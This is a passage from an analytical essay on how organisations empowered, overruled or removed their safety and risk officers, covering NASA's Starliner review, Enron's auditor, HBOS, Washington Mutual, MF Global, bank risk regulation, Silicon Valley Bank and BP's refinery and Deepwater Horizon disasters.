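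In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category also covers any accident that does more than $2 million of damage, so the label alone does not mean that the crew nearly died. Jared Isaacman, who now ran the agency, said the goal of having two companies that could carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. A week later NASA replaced the head of space operations, who retired, and the manager of the commercial crew programme, who moved to another post. *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* notes that Isaacman's announcement of the changes did not mention Starliner.

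### NASA's technical authorities in 2026

The panel's next annual report, published the same month, was harsher. NASA's summary of it lists technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. The panel criticised NASA for never declaring a mishap during the flight. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the panel found this had left staff at NASA and Boeing unsure who owned the decisions and the risk. The panel also warned that NASA's workforce would fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960.

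Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists the panel's four principles for a technical authority: independence from cost and schedule, the same standards for every programme, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders. The Columbia board had asked for much of this in 2003. Staff cuts can leave a technical authority formally independent but without the engineers it needs to check anything.

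In May 2026 NASA reorganised again. Isaacman (2026), in *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, announced that the associate administrator, one of the agency's most senior officials, would also become its chief engineer. The heads of NASA's mission directorates would report directly to the administrator. Isaacman argued that this made the associate administrator's advice more objective and brought NASA closer to what the Columbia board had wanted. The argument has some merit, since the chief engineer gains rank and stands outside the chain of command for missions. But the chief engineer now also oversees the field centres, and Isaacman wanted the technical authorities to help achieve NASA's goals with "rigorous impatience". He also ordered recommendations for strengthening the authorities while preserving their independence.

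At a public meeting in June, a panel member reported that NASA had clarified who was responsible for what during commercial crew missions. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) adds that NASA and Boeing had closed 22 of the 28 anomalies the panel member counted from the flight, and that the next launch, without a crew, still had no firm date. In October, the panel was about to recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for landing astronauts on the Moon, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026).

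### A customer without competitors

An executive could object that the Navy's example is irrelevant to a company, because the Navy doesn't lose customers to a rival when a submarine stays in port. A company may lose sales for good when its safety staff hold up a product, so it has a stronger reason to take away their power.

This is partly right, but a lack of competitors cannot explain the Navy's record on its own. NASA had no American competitor in human spaceflight during the shuttle years, yet it neglected its safety offices. Competition does not make a strong safety programme impossible, either. Deborah Grubbe, the safety director of the chemical company DuPont, appeared at the same congressional hearing as the admirals and credited leadership from the top, intensive training and rewards for employees who bring problems to light. But that is the company's own account, and all of those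 practices depend on leaders who want them, so a later chief executive could end them without anyone's approval.

The Navy's position as a customer probably matters more. It can refuse to accept a submarine, and its engineers know enough to tell when it should. NASA was Boeing's customer too, but the inquiry found that its hands-off contract left it knowing too little about Starliner. NASA also wanted Boeing to succeed so that it would not depend on SpaceX alone, which made refusing harder.

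A company that builds and sells its own product has no such customer inside it. Either a buyer with its own engineers, as the Air Force has in the Aerospace Corporation, or a regulator has to be able to refuse the product. A regulator's refusal can also apply to every competitor at once, so that a firm with a strong safety staff does not lose business to one with a weaker staff.

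## Auditors and bank risk officers who were overruled or removed, 2001 to 2023

The Navy can use its position as a customer to demand more checking, but the energy trading company Enron, an important customer of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, wanted less. In finance, specialists often have to tell a profitable client, or a colleague who brings in the money, that a deal is unsafe. The firms compete with each other, and outsiders bear much of the loss when a large one fails. Banks also publish enough about their risk officers for economists to compare many of them.

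### Enron and its auditor

Auditors check whether a company's accounts fairly represent its finances, and that company pays their fees. Andersen, Enron's auditor, had a Professional Standards Group that advised its audit teams on difficult accounting questions. Carl Bass, a member of the group, began objecting to Enron's accounting in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*.

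Some of Bass's objections concerned partnerships that Enron kept off its books. Enron backed some of its derivative contracts with its own shares, so a fall in its share price would shrink the backing just when the company was most likely to need it. According to Fox News, Bass also questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to report in 2000 on a deal with the video-rental chain Blockbuster.

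Federal prosecutors later wrote in an indictment that Andersen's Enron audit team had "directly contravened" the accounting method approved by the firm's specialists, the Professional Standards Group. The group had the expertise to judge Enron's deals, but in practice the people running the account could treat its judgement as advice.

Enron executives complained about Carl Bass to David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of the account, according to Duncan's lawyer. A handwritten note by an Andersen executive reads "Client sees need to replace Carl". In 2001 Andersen took Bass off Enron's work. According to a later account carried by CBS News, Andersen removed him from the standards group altogether. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit, so Duncan's office had a strong financial reason to keep Enron satisfied.

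Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The next year, a criminal case over the shredding of Enron documents put its auditor, Arthur Andersen, out of business. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005. Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor. Executives who want a more agreeable auditor now have to persuade those directors.

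Although Bass had objected at the time, the Texas board that licenses accountants stripped him and another former Andersen partner of their licences for violating professional standards in their Enron audits. The two were still fighting the decision nearly ten years after Enron's collapse, according to the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*. An auditor who objects but stays at the firm may later be held responsible for its work.

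### HBOS and the review that supported the bank

HBOS, one of Britain's largest mortgage lenders, made Paul Moore its head of group regulatory risk in 2002. *Paul Moore's memo in full* (Moore, 2009) describes the job as overseeing executives' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks. Moore reported to the chief financial officer.

Moore later told a parliamentary committee that the bank had been going "too fast". He also said people who checked on others at HBOS faced threatening and unpleasant behaviour, according to City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*. He thought the reporting line was a conflict of interest because the executives who received warnings were also responsible for the growth those warnings might slow.

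HBOS removed Moore from his post in late 2004, and he said it was because of his warnings. KPMG, the bank's auditor, reviewed the matter in 2005 and supported the bank. Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job* quotes KPMG's finding that Moore had not lost his post for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions". Moore took HBOS to an employment tribunal, and The Independent reports that the case ended in a settlement.

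KPMG was judging a client that paid it, so its review deserves less weight than an outsider's. The finding could still be right, and a settlement does not prove why the bank dismissed someone.

The evidence about the risk function as a whole is better. The FSA knew of weaknesses in the bank's risk management by the end of 2002, and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers confirmed them. In December 2004 the FSA found that group risk still had too little influence over the business. The function was therefore weak throughout Moore's time there, and his removal looks at least as much like a result of that weakness as a cause of it.

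HBOS needed a rescue in 2008. The journalist Ian Fraser puts the taxpayer bailout of its new owner, Lloyds, at £21 billion. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards titled its 2013 report on the failure *An accident waiting to happen*, a phrase that, according to The Herald, the FSA had applied to HBOS years before its collapse. The commission estimated that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made the bank insolvent even without its funding problems (UK Parliament, *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"*, 2013).

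The commission's chairman praised Moore as a valuable whistleblower. But Moore oversaw compliance with the regulator's rules, and HBOS failed mainly because of bad lending and investments, so nobody can be very confident that he would have prevented those losses if he had stayed.

### Washington Mutual's risk officer loses his place in meetings

Ronald Cathcart had a much broader job than Moore. He joined Washington Mutual, a large American savings bank, as chief risk officer in December 2005. By then its executives had decided to move from traditional fixed-rate mortgages to riskier loans with higher margins.

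Many of the new loans were option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages on which the borrower could pay less than the interest due. For example, the interest on a $400,000 loan at 7% is about $2,330 a month, so a borrower who pays $1,300 adds more than $1,000 to the debt every month. The borrower can usually refinance while house prices are rising, but not once they fall.

Ronald Cathcart told a Senate subcommittee that he had found a risk department isolated from the rest of the bank (*Statement of Ronald J. Cathcart*, 2010). He placed risk managers in the bank's four business units, set up risk committees and tightened the criteria for subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit. The bank made far fewer new subprime loans in 2006 than in 2005, and he attributed the drop partly to the tighter controls.

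Cathcart's department set the limits, but the business units had to apply them. The department had no operational control over Long Beach Mortgage, Washington Mutual's subprime lender, and could not enforce the underwriting rules there. Cathcart sent executives and the board many reports about weak controls.

His predecessor, James Vanasek, described a similar struggle. The Los Angeles Times' *Former WaMu risk officers say warnings were ignored* reports that he told the subcommittee the bank's advertising line implied it would always find a way to make a loan, and that this summed up management's attitude. The chief executive, Kerry Killinger, testified that he had tried to fix Long Beach and reduce lending.

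As losses grew in late 2007, executives began leaving Cathcart out of their meetings about the crisis. He stopped receiving board papers in advance, and management, which set the board's agenda, dropped him from it. He worried that directors and regulators were not seeing up-to-date loss estimates, so he spoke to both. In February 2008 he told a director that he could no longer do his job. Within several weeks Killinger, who was both chairman and chief executive, fired him.

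Washington Mutual's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was little help. The Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, quotes Cathcart as saying that the agency believed in "self-regulation" and was more tolerant than the two other bank regulators he had dealt with. The report attributes the agency's reluctance to act partly to its deference to the managers it supervised. Regulators seized the bank in September 2008.

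Cathcart had reason to describe his own record favourably, but he was not the only one who complained. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, whose subcommittee investigated, found that executives had gone ahead despite repeated warnings from inside and outside the bank. Most of the damage was probably done before Cathcart was dismissed, since the bad loans were already on the books. But in early 2008 executives could still hide the size of the losses, and they excluded Cathcart, who was responsible for telling the board.

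### MF Global narrows the job

The broker MF Global changed its chief risk officer's powers without changing the title. When Michael Roseman took the post in August 2008, he reported directly to the chief executive and also oversaw compliance. Jon Corzine, who had previously run the investment bank Goldman Sachs, became chief executive in 2010.

Under Corzine, MF Global bought the bonds of heavily indebted European governments and borrowed against them until they matured. The trade would make money if the governments repaid, but if the bonds' price fell before then, the firm might have to give its lenders more cash. Roseman worried that it might not have enough. In October 2010, with the positions approaching $3.5 billion to $4 billion, he raised his concerns with Corzine and others, New Jersey 101.5 reported. They challenged his risk scenarios, according to CNNMoney (2012).

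The firm told Roseman in January 2011 that it was replacing him. He later testified that his views on risk "certainly played a factor" (Fox Business, *Ex-MF Global Risk Officer Says Ousted After Warnings*). His successor, Michael Stockman, had no authority to weigh in on how the trades might affect the firm as a whole, including whether they might undermine investors' confidence in it. One member of Congress suggested that MF Global had replaced Roseman with a "yes man", which Stockman denied.

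New chief executives often choose their own senior staff, so the replacement alone would prove little, but the narrower job is stronger evidence. The bet on European debt had grown to $6.3 billion by 2011, and that October investors and clients did lose confidence. MF Global went bankrupt at the end of the month with about $1.2 billion missing from customer accounts.

In all these disputes, someone whose plans or income depended on the risky business could remove the person who objected to it, or have them removed. At Washington Mutual, access to the board did not solve this because the chief executive was also its chair.

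### Do banks with stronger risk officers take less risk?

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) compared just over seventy of the largest listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1995 to 2010, including firms that neither failed nor needed a rescue.

Ellul and Yerramilli used the companies' public filings to build a risk management index for each company in each year. Most of the index concerns the chief risk officer: whether the company has one, whether the officer ranks as an executive, whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The rest concerns whether an independent member of the board's risk committee has banking experience and whether the committee meets more often than those at other banks. They combined these measures using principal component analysis,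 which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation in them.

The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. Companies with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, better operating results and higher stock returns during it. Over the whole period, companies with a higher index in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

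A correlation like this could arise even if risk officers had no effect, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. But a bank that plans to take more risk may first build a bigger risk department, which would make the department look less effective than it is.

Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by using the previous year's index, which the current year's losses could not have caused. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any constant trait, such as a long tradition of caution. But a bank that becomes more cautious in a given year, perhaps under a new chief executive, may promote its risk officer and cut its lending at the same time. The study cannot fully separate the officer's effect from that of the change in attitude.

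The index also measures rank, pay and committees, which are easier to see from outside than influence. Washington Mutual could exclude Cathcart from meetings for months without changing his title, and an index built from annual filings would hardly show it. Tail risk measures losses to shareholders but leaves out losses to taxpayers and other banks, which a bank has the least reason to avoid.

Other research supports some parts of the index but not others. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive had higher share returns and returns on equity during the crisis. This suggests the reporting line matters as well as the officer's rank.

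Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and thought them worth taking for shareholders. Ellul and Yerramilli count experience on the risk committee in a bank's favour in their index, so their overall result does not show that each component helps. There is better evidence that a senior, well-connected risk officer helps than that expert directors do.

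### The rules that followed

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a large American bank could decide whether to have a chief risk officer. In 2014 the Federal Reserve adopted Regulation YY under a law Congress passed after the crisis. The current text, in the eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2014), requires bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer who has experience with large, complex financial firms. A parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) covers holding companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets.

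The risk officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, which is chaired by an outside director. The committee must receive the officer's reports at least quarterly. The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks. However, the regulation does not give the committee a veto over the officer's dismissal.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks in the United States, adopted guidelines in 2014 called "heightened standards" for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Under these guidelines, the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive.

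The European Union's 2013 capital requirements directive contains a similar protection. Under Article 76, a bank may not remove its head of risk without prior approval from the directors who oversee its executives. An amendment that member states had to apply from January 2026 extends this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

| | Regulation YY | OCC heightened standards | EU Article 76 |
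|---|---|---|---|
| Which banks? | Holding companies with $50 billion or more | Banks supervised by the OCC with $50 billion or more | Banks generally, though at a small bank another senior person may do the job |
| Access to the board | Direct reporting to the risk committee | Unrestricted access | Direct access to the supervising directors when necessary |
| Who approves removal? | No requirement | Board or risk committee | The supervising directors |

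Article 76 would have made it harder for HBOS or Washington Mutual to dismiss a risk officer quietly, because an executive would have needed directors to agree, and they could have asked why. The directors could still have agreed, particularly if they had only heard about the officer from the chief executive. A rule about dismissal also doesn't stop executives from leaving the officer out of meetings, as they did with Cathcart, and waiting for the officer to resign.

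### Silicon Valley Bank's missing risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, was legally required to have a chief risk officer but went about eight months without an active one. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April 2022 and left the company in October. Her successor, Kim Olson, started in December, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023). The bank failed on 10 March 2023.

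The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its April 2023 review, found that Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer, board and other managers had all failed to see that its programme for improving risk management was not working. Her case therefore differs from those of people whose banks removed them after they gave warnings. The bank and its supervisors both concluded that she lacked the experience to do the job at a bank of that size, and the chief executive said in February 2022 that he intended to replace her.

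A committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the department in the meantime. Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation of Regulation YY, but decided not to because the bank was actively looking for a qualified replacement. The decision was defensible, since a hurried appointment might have produced another unsuitable officer, but the bank faced no formal penalty for a vacancy that lasted most of the year.

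The chief risk officer's access to the board had been weak even when the post was filled. In May 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and California's state regulator wrote to the bank's directors that the risk committee had held no private sessions with the officer and relied heavily on the chief executive to assess her performance. She formally reported to both the directors and the chief executive, but the directors had left much of their share of supervising her to him.

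The letter also found that the bank's management-level risk committees were only advisory and that business-line committees made most decisions. The risk department had no clear way to challenge them. Executives' pay had no real link to how well they managed risk.

The bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, whose value falls when interest rates rise. Its customers could withdraw their deposits at any time, and most of those deposits were too large for government insurance to cover fully. The bank estimated how a change in rates would affect the value of its assets minus its liabilities, and for years the estimated effect had exceeded the bank's own limits. The risk committee heard about this, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did.

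In April 2022, the month the chief risk officer stopped work, the bank changed the model that produced this measure to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. This made the deposits look like a better match for the long-term bonds and lowered the reported risk, although the bank held the same bonds and deposits as before. The Federal Reserve called the change poorly supported.

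The bank did something similar in October. Its stress test showed that it might not have enough cash to survive a month of heavy withdrawals, with a shortfall of roughly $18 billion at the end of August. Managers changed two assumptions; one change lowered the cash the test required by about $8 billion and the other by about $5 billion. The Federal Reserve could not tell what they had intended, but said that changing assumptions is not an appropriate way to get back within a limit. The bank lacked a strong risk officer, who would be expected to catch such changes.

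The vacancy does not fully explain the failure. The bank had spent years growing faster than its controls, and in 2020 supervisors had described its risk function as immature and short of authority, tools and resources. A good officer who arrived in April 2022 would have inherited the bonds and could have pushed the bank to raise more cash, though possibly at a loss. The Federal Reserve (2023) mainly blamed senior managers and directors for what it called "a textbook case of mismanagement", and also criticised its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

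Accounts differ on why the supervisors were cautious. Some told the reviewers they had felt pressure after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising them. Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve for much of that time, replied that no such policy existed and that he had told staff not to go easy on banks, according to Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports*. The bank's good profits also seem to have reassured the supervisors. They rated its management satisfactory for 2018, 2019 and 2020 while describing serious weaknesses in how it managed risk.

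Regulation YY required large banks to have a chief risk officer, a reporting line for that officer and a risk committee, but it could not ensure that banks would fill the post quickly, that directors would want to hear from the officer privately, or that supervisors would enforce the rule while profits were good.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, Regulation YY still required a chief risk officer, with the same $100 billion threshold. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* (2026), which lists its main regulatory actions from late November 2025 to May 2026, includes no change to the requirement.

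The OCC's guidelines are less secure. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising their threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion. This would reduce the number of banking organisations covered from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*. The OCC could still apply the guidelines to a smaller bank it considered highly complex or unusually risky. Its bulletins up to mid-November 2026 include no final version.

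The OCC argues that its guidelines are too prescriptive, and it expects the banks it would exempt to keep managing risk well. Many of those banks would still need a chief risk officer under Regulation YY, but they would no longer be covered by the only American standard that gives directors a say in the officer's removal. The EU, meanwhile, is extending that protection to more posts.

Examiners have also lost some of their freedom to criticise weak risk management. In August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, issued a rule that generally lets examiners require a bank to correct a practice only if it has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026) notes that the definition of harm covers capital, earnings, liquidity and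 other financial measures, but not the quality of management. Examiners can still act on a violation of banking law without showing harm, so they could criticise a bank for lacking a chief risk officer where the law requires one. The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine "Unsafe Or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

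Supporters of the change can cite Silicon Valley Bank too. In 2022 its supervisors produced detailed findings about committees, audit plans and reporting, but did not recognise how dangerous its bonds and deposits had become. They might have done better to pay more attention to the finances. But the bank's risk function was visibly weak by 2020, when the bank was profitable and still had time to avoid the losses. An examiner who noticed the same weakness today would have to show that it could reasonably be expected to cost the bank money, which is hardest to do while the bank is doing well.

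## BP's safety offices before and after its two disasters, 2005 onward

Executives at the oil company BP took comfort from a low injury rate at their refinery in Texas City, Texas, much as good profits reassured Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors. But the refinery's own safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone" within 12 to 18 months. BP had two disasters in just over five years and created new safety offices after each, so its history shows what safety staff can gain after an accident and how secure those gains are.

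### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how they pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15, all of them contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

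In 2002 BP's engineers had proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. Overfilling was also routine. In more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range.

The refinery had made a record profit of more than $1 billion in 2004, and the explosion caused losses of more than $1.5 billion. Like NASA, BP neglected a danger that proved very expensive for the organisation itself.

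### Slips, falls and explosions

BP measured both personal safety and process safety, but rewarded its staff only for personal safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including neighbours.

| | Personal safety | Process safety |
|---|---|---|
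| Typical precautions | Hard hats, seat belts, rules for working at heights | Testing relief valves, inspecting pipes, repairing alarms |
| Typical measure | Injuries per 100 workers a year | Leaks, overdue inspections, unfinished repairs |
| Trend before the explosion | "Best ever" injury rate, reported in July 2004 | Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year between 2002 and 2004 |
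| Part of the refinery's bonus scheme in 2004? | Yes | No |

A company can improve its injury rate by getting people to wear seat belts, without fixing corroded pipes. The official rate also leaves out deaths. Managers raised the 2004 bonus scores even though three workers died at Texas City that year.

Cost counted for half of the bonus formula and safety for a tenth, and the injury rate was the only safety measure. The refinery had dropped the completion of process safety tasks from the formula in 2003. It completed 95% of those tasks on time in 2002 but 79% in 2004. Its process safety manager linked the fall to the change in bonuses, though tight budgets may also have contributed. BP's head of safety for refining later said that executives had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

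The federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), made a similar mistake. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, so it gave too little attention to a refinery with few injuries and many leaks.

### The process safety staff lose their place

Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had a central process safety group that answered to a senior vice president. After BP merged with Amoco in 1999, it disbanded the group and left most of the work to individual businesses. A loosely organised committee shared good practice among the refineries. The change saved money, but nobody formally assessed how it would affect safety.

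BP's Texas City refinery had a manager and four coordinators for process safety. They led every hazard study and oversaw reviews of 1,500 to 2,000 plant changes a year. From 2001 to 2004, they belonged to a department that served several plants and did not report directly to the head of the refinery.

These staff understood the danger. In 2004 the manager and two BP colleagues warned in a published article about three accidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland that injury figures are a poor guide to process safety. That August, Texas City's managers heard in a presentation that their refinery accounted for more than 90% of the year's process safety losses across BP's refineries, and that process safety accidents are easy to ignore because they are rare.

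At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP appointed an outside panel to examine its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) became known as the Baker panel after its chairman, James Baker, a former secretary of state. Its members included Frank Bowman, the admiral who had described Naval Reactors to Congress after the *Columbia* accident.

The Baker panel found "a number of weak process safety voices". It listed seven offices and posts with some role in process safety, but three executives who also had to meet cost and production targets made many of the most important decisions about the refineries. One of the seven was a Safety and Operations group that BP formed after the explosion. Its head reported directly to the chief executive, so the panel evidently did not think such a reporting line was enough.

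Investigators disagreed about whether BP had knowingly saved money at the expense of safety. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that the panel had found no evidence of this, while the Chemical Safety Board blamed "drastic cost-cutting". The panel itself said only that it lacked the information to decide, partly because it had not seen detailed budget requests.

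The board had stronger evidence about the effect of the cuts than the panel had about the motive. BP told its refineries to cut their budgets by 25% in 1999. After the three deaths, it asked for another 25% cut for 2005, and the head of Texas City got less than half of that money restored. If executives believed the injury figures, they could have ordered these cuts without intending to trade lives for money.

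### An ombudsman whose contract could expire

BP had a confidential hotline that let workers report dangers without going through their managers, but it received only two process safety concerns from the US refineries in 2005. Most of the hourly workers the panel interviewed had never heard of it, and others doubted that it was anonymous.

In 2006 BP appointed Stanley Sporkin, a retired federal judge, as ombudsman for its American workers. *BP plans to get rid of safety watchdog, sources say* (Griffin and Fitzpatrick, 2010) reports that BP set up the office under pressure from Congress after the Texas City explosion and a large oil spill in Alaska. *BP gets an ombudsman* (Beard, 2006) describes a staff of two running a 24-hour call centre. The office later had five full-time staff, according to Neftegaz.RU.

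Sporkin was not a BP employee and could order investigations by outsiders. But BP paid for the office under a contract it could let expire.

The office was useful to BP as well as to its workers. In *Stanley Sporkin Answers Questions About Ombuds* (2011), Sporkin explained that employees who didn't trust their supervisors had been taking their concerns to outsiders, who often went to the authorities without telling the company. An ombudsman gave BP a chance to hear about a problem first. An in-house office could also do this if workers trusted it.

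By July 2010 the office had registered 202 concerns, more than half of them from BP's Alaskan business, according to Leopold's *Dangerous Cost Cuts at Alyeska Pipeline*. One case came from Kenneth Abbott, a contractor who had lost his job. The BP Office of the Ombudsman (2010) reported its findings on his allegations in an April 2010 letter, beginning with the notice clause his employer had apparently used to end his contract.

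Some employees in Alaska told Truthout that the ombudsman had neglected their safety concerns. BP replied that some cases took longer than others and that the office dealt with urgent ones first.

In July 2010, sources close to the office told CNN that BP had been trying to shut it down and disliked having independent investigators pursue complaints. That October, BP said it would not extend the office beyond June 2011. ProPublica's *BP to Shutter the Safety Watchdog, Despite Rise in Employee Concerns* (2010) reported that concerns had been rising. Such a rise can mean that a workplace is becoming more dangerous or that workers have begun to trust the office, and neither is a good reason to close it.

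BP argued that its own system for handling complaints would eventually make the ombudsman unnecessary. A company spokesman said the office would stay open until internal processes were "sufficiently robust", according to *BP considers ending whistleblower program*. This was a reasonable goal, but BP itself would decide when it had been met. Glenn Trimmer, a union leader at the Prudhoe Bay oil field in Alaska, wanted the office to stay open because it was among the best options for workers who could not resolve a problem with management. Another critic warned that workers would stop raising concerns openly if it closed.

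The office was apparently still open in August 2011, past the June deadline. Later press coverage is sparse and does not show when the office closed.

BP may also have weakened its safety staff in Alaska. ProPublica's *The Questions BP Didn't Answer* (2010) includes a question about the Alaskan business moving its safety team down a level, so that the team lost its direct line to the unit's president. BP did not reply, so it is hard to know how much difference the move made. But more than half of the ombudsman's cases came from Alaska, which made it an odd place to distance safety staff from the president.

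### Deepwater Horizon

The Baker panel had examined only refineries, because a refinery had exploded. On 20 April 2010 BP lost control of Macondo, a well in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil and gas escaped, and an explosion on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* killed 11 people. The disaster caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

A national commission appointed by President Obama traced the blowout to "a failure of management" at BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the contractor Halliburton, according to the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011). The commission believed better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout.

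BP reorganised its engineering early in 2010, months before the blowout. ENR's *Deepwater report shows human error not mechanical failure root of disaster* reports that the commission's chief investigator, Fred Bartlit, listed the effects of that reorganisation among his team's findings. The team also found that BP had known for years about problems with Halliburton's staff and work.

These findings do not show that the reorganisation caused the disaster. It could not explain the failures at Transocean and Halliburton, and the commission's main conclusion covered all three companies. BP had reorganised engineers rather than closed a safety office. Still, constant reorganisation had worried people at Texas City too. The refinery had nine managers in the decade from 1997, and weeks before the explosion there, consultants told its leaders they had never seen so many leadership changes in so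 short a time.

Besides criticising the three companies, a later study by two national academies found that the industry and its regulators had paid more attention to exploration and production than to safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill* (2011).

### A safety division with the power to intervene

In September 2010 BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a new safety and operational risk division. According to EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division* (2010), the division would audit compliance with common standards across BP and could intervene in any of the company's technical activities. Its head, Mark Bly, reported directly to Dudley.

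BP placed the division's experts in its operating units, including refineries and exploration projects, but they belonged to the division. This was close to the mix of involvement and independence that Woods had recommended for NASA.

BP had also appointed a new safety chief after Texas City. A spokesman argued that Bly's role would be stronger because he would have representatives in each business unit with authority to step in when work fell below BP's standards, Claims Journal (2010) reported. If the division worked as BP described, it was an improvement on the weak offices the Baker panel had found. The division was fully operational by June 2011, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011).

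In *BP Safety Chief*, Consumer Watchdog objected that Bly was already BP's head of safety and operations and had led the company's own investigation of the blowout, which in the group's view put much of the blame on Transocean and Halliburton. The objection to promoting an insider is fair, but the complaint about blame is weaker because the national commission also held both contractors partly responsible.

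BP also said it would review its incentives, which critics had said encouraged managers to put profit ahead of safety. That review may have mattered as much as the new division, because the bonus scheme at Texas City had worked against the safety staff by rewarding cost savings five times as heavily as safety.

The division is hard to judge from outside. Figures on leaks and fires would help, but they can also fall because a company sells its oldest plants. Better evidence would be a record of how often the division's staff stopped work, and whether Dudley supported them when a delay was expensive, but little public information exists on this. Independent accounts of the division mostly date from its first year and do not show whether it kept its powers through BP's later reorganisations.

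### Who could make BP keep its promises

The Baker panel warned BP not to neglect its recommendations when profits fell or managers changed, and asked the board of directors to hire an independent monitor for at least five years. John Browne, then chief executive, accepted the recommendations, including the monitor, according to Fox News' *Report cites unsafe conditions at BP refineries before deadly Texas City explosion*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) also asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

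BP had no legal duty to accept either body's recommendations. A later chief executive could also have moved the embedded safety experts back under local managers, much as BP had broken up Amoco's central group. Congress had pushed for an ombudsman, but BP still controlled the contract.

OSHA had more power. After the explosion it found 301 serious, wilful violations at Texas City, and BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history. The settlement also required BP to hire an expert to audit process safety at the refinery. BP could not drop the audit when its priorities changed, just as the owner of the Millstone nuclear plants could not refuse outside monitoring.

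But OSHA did not use all of its power. In 1992, when Amoco owned the refinery, the agency cited a similar stack there as unsafe, then withdrew the citation as part of a settlement. Even after the explosion, it did not comprehensively inspect any of the refinery's other 29 process units.

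## Boeing and Uber: safety staff under schedule pressure, 2016 to 2026

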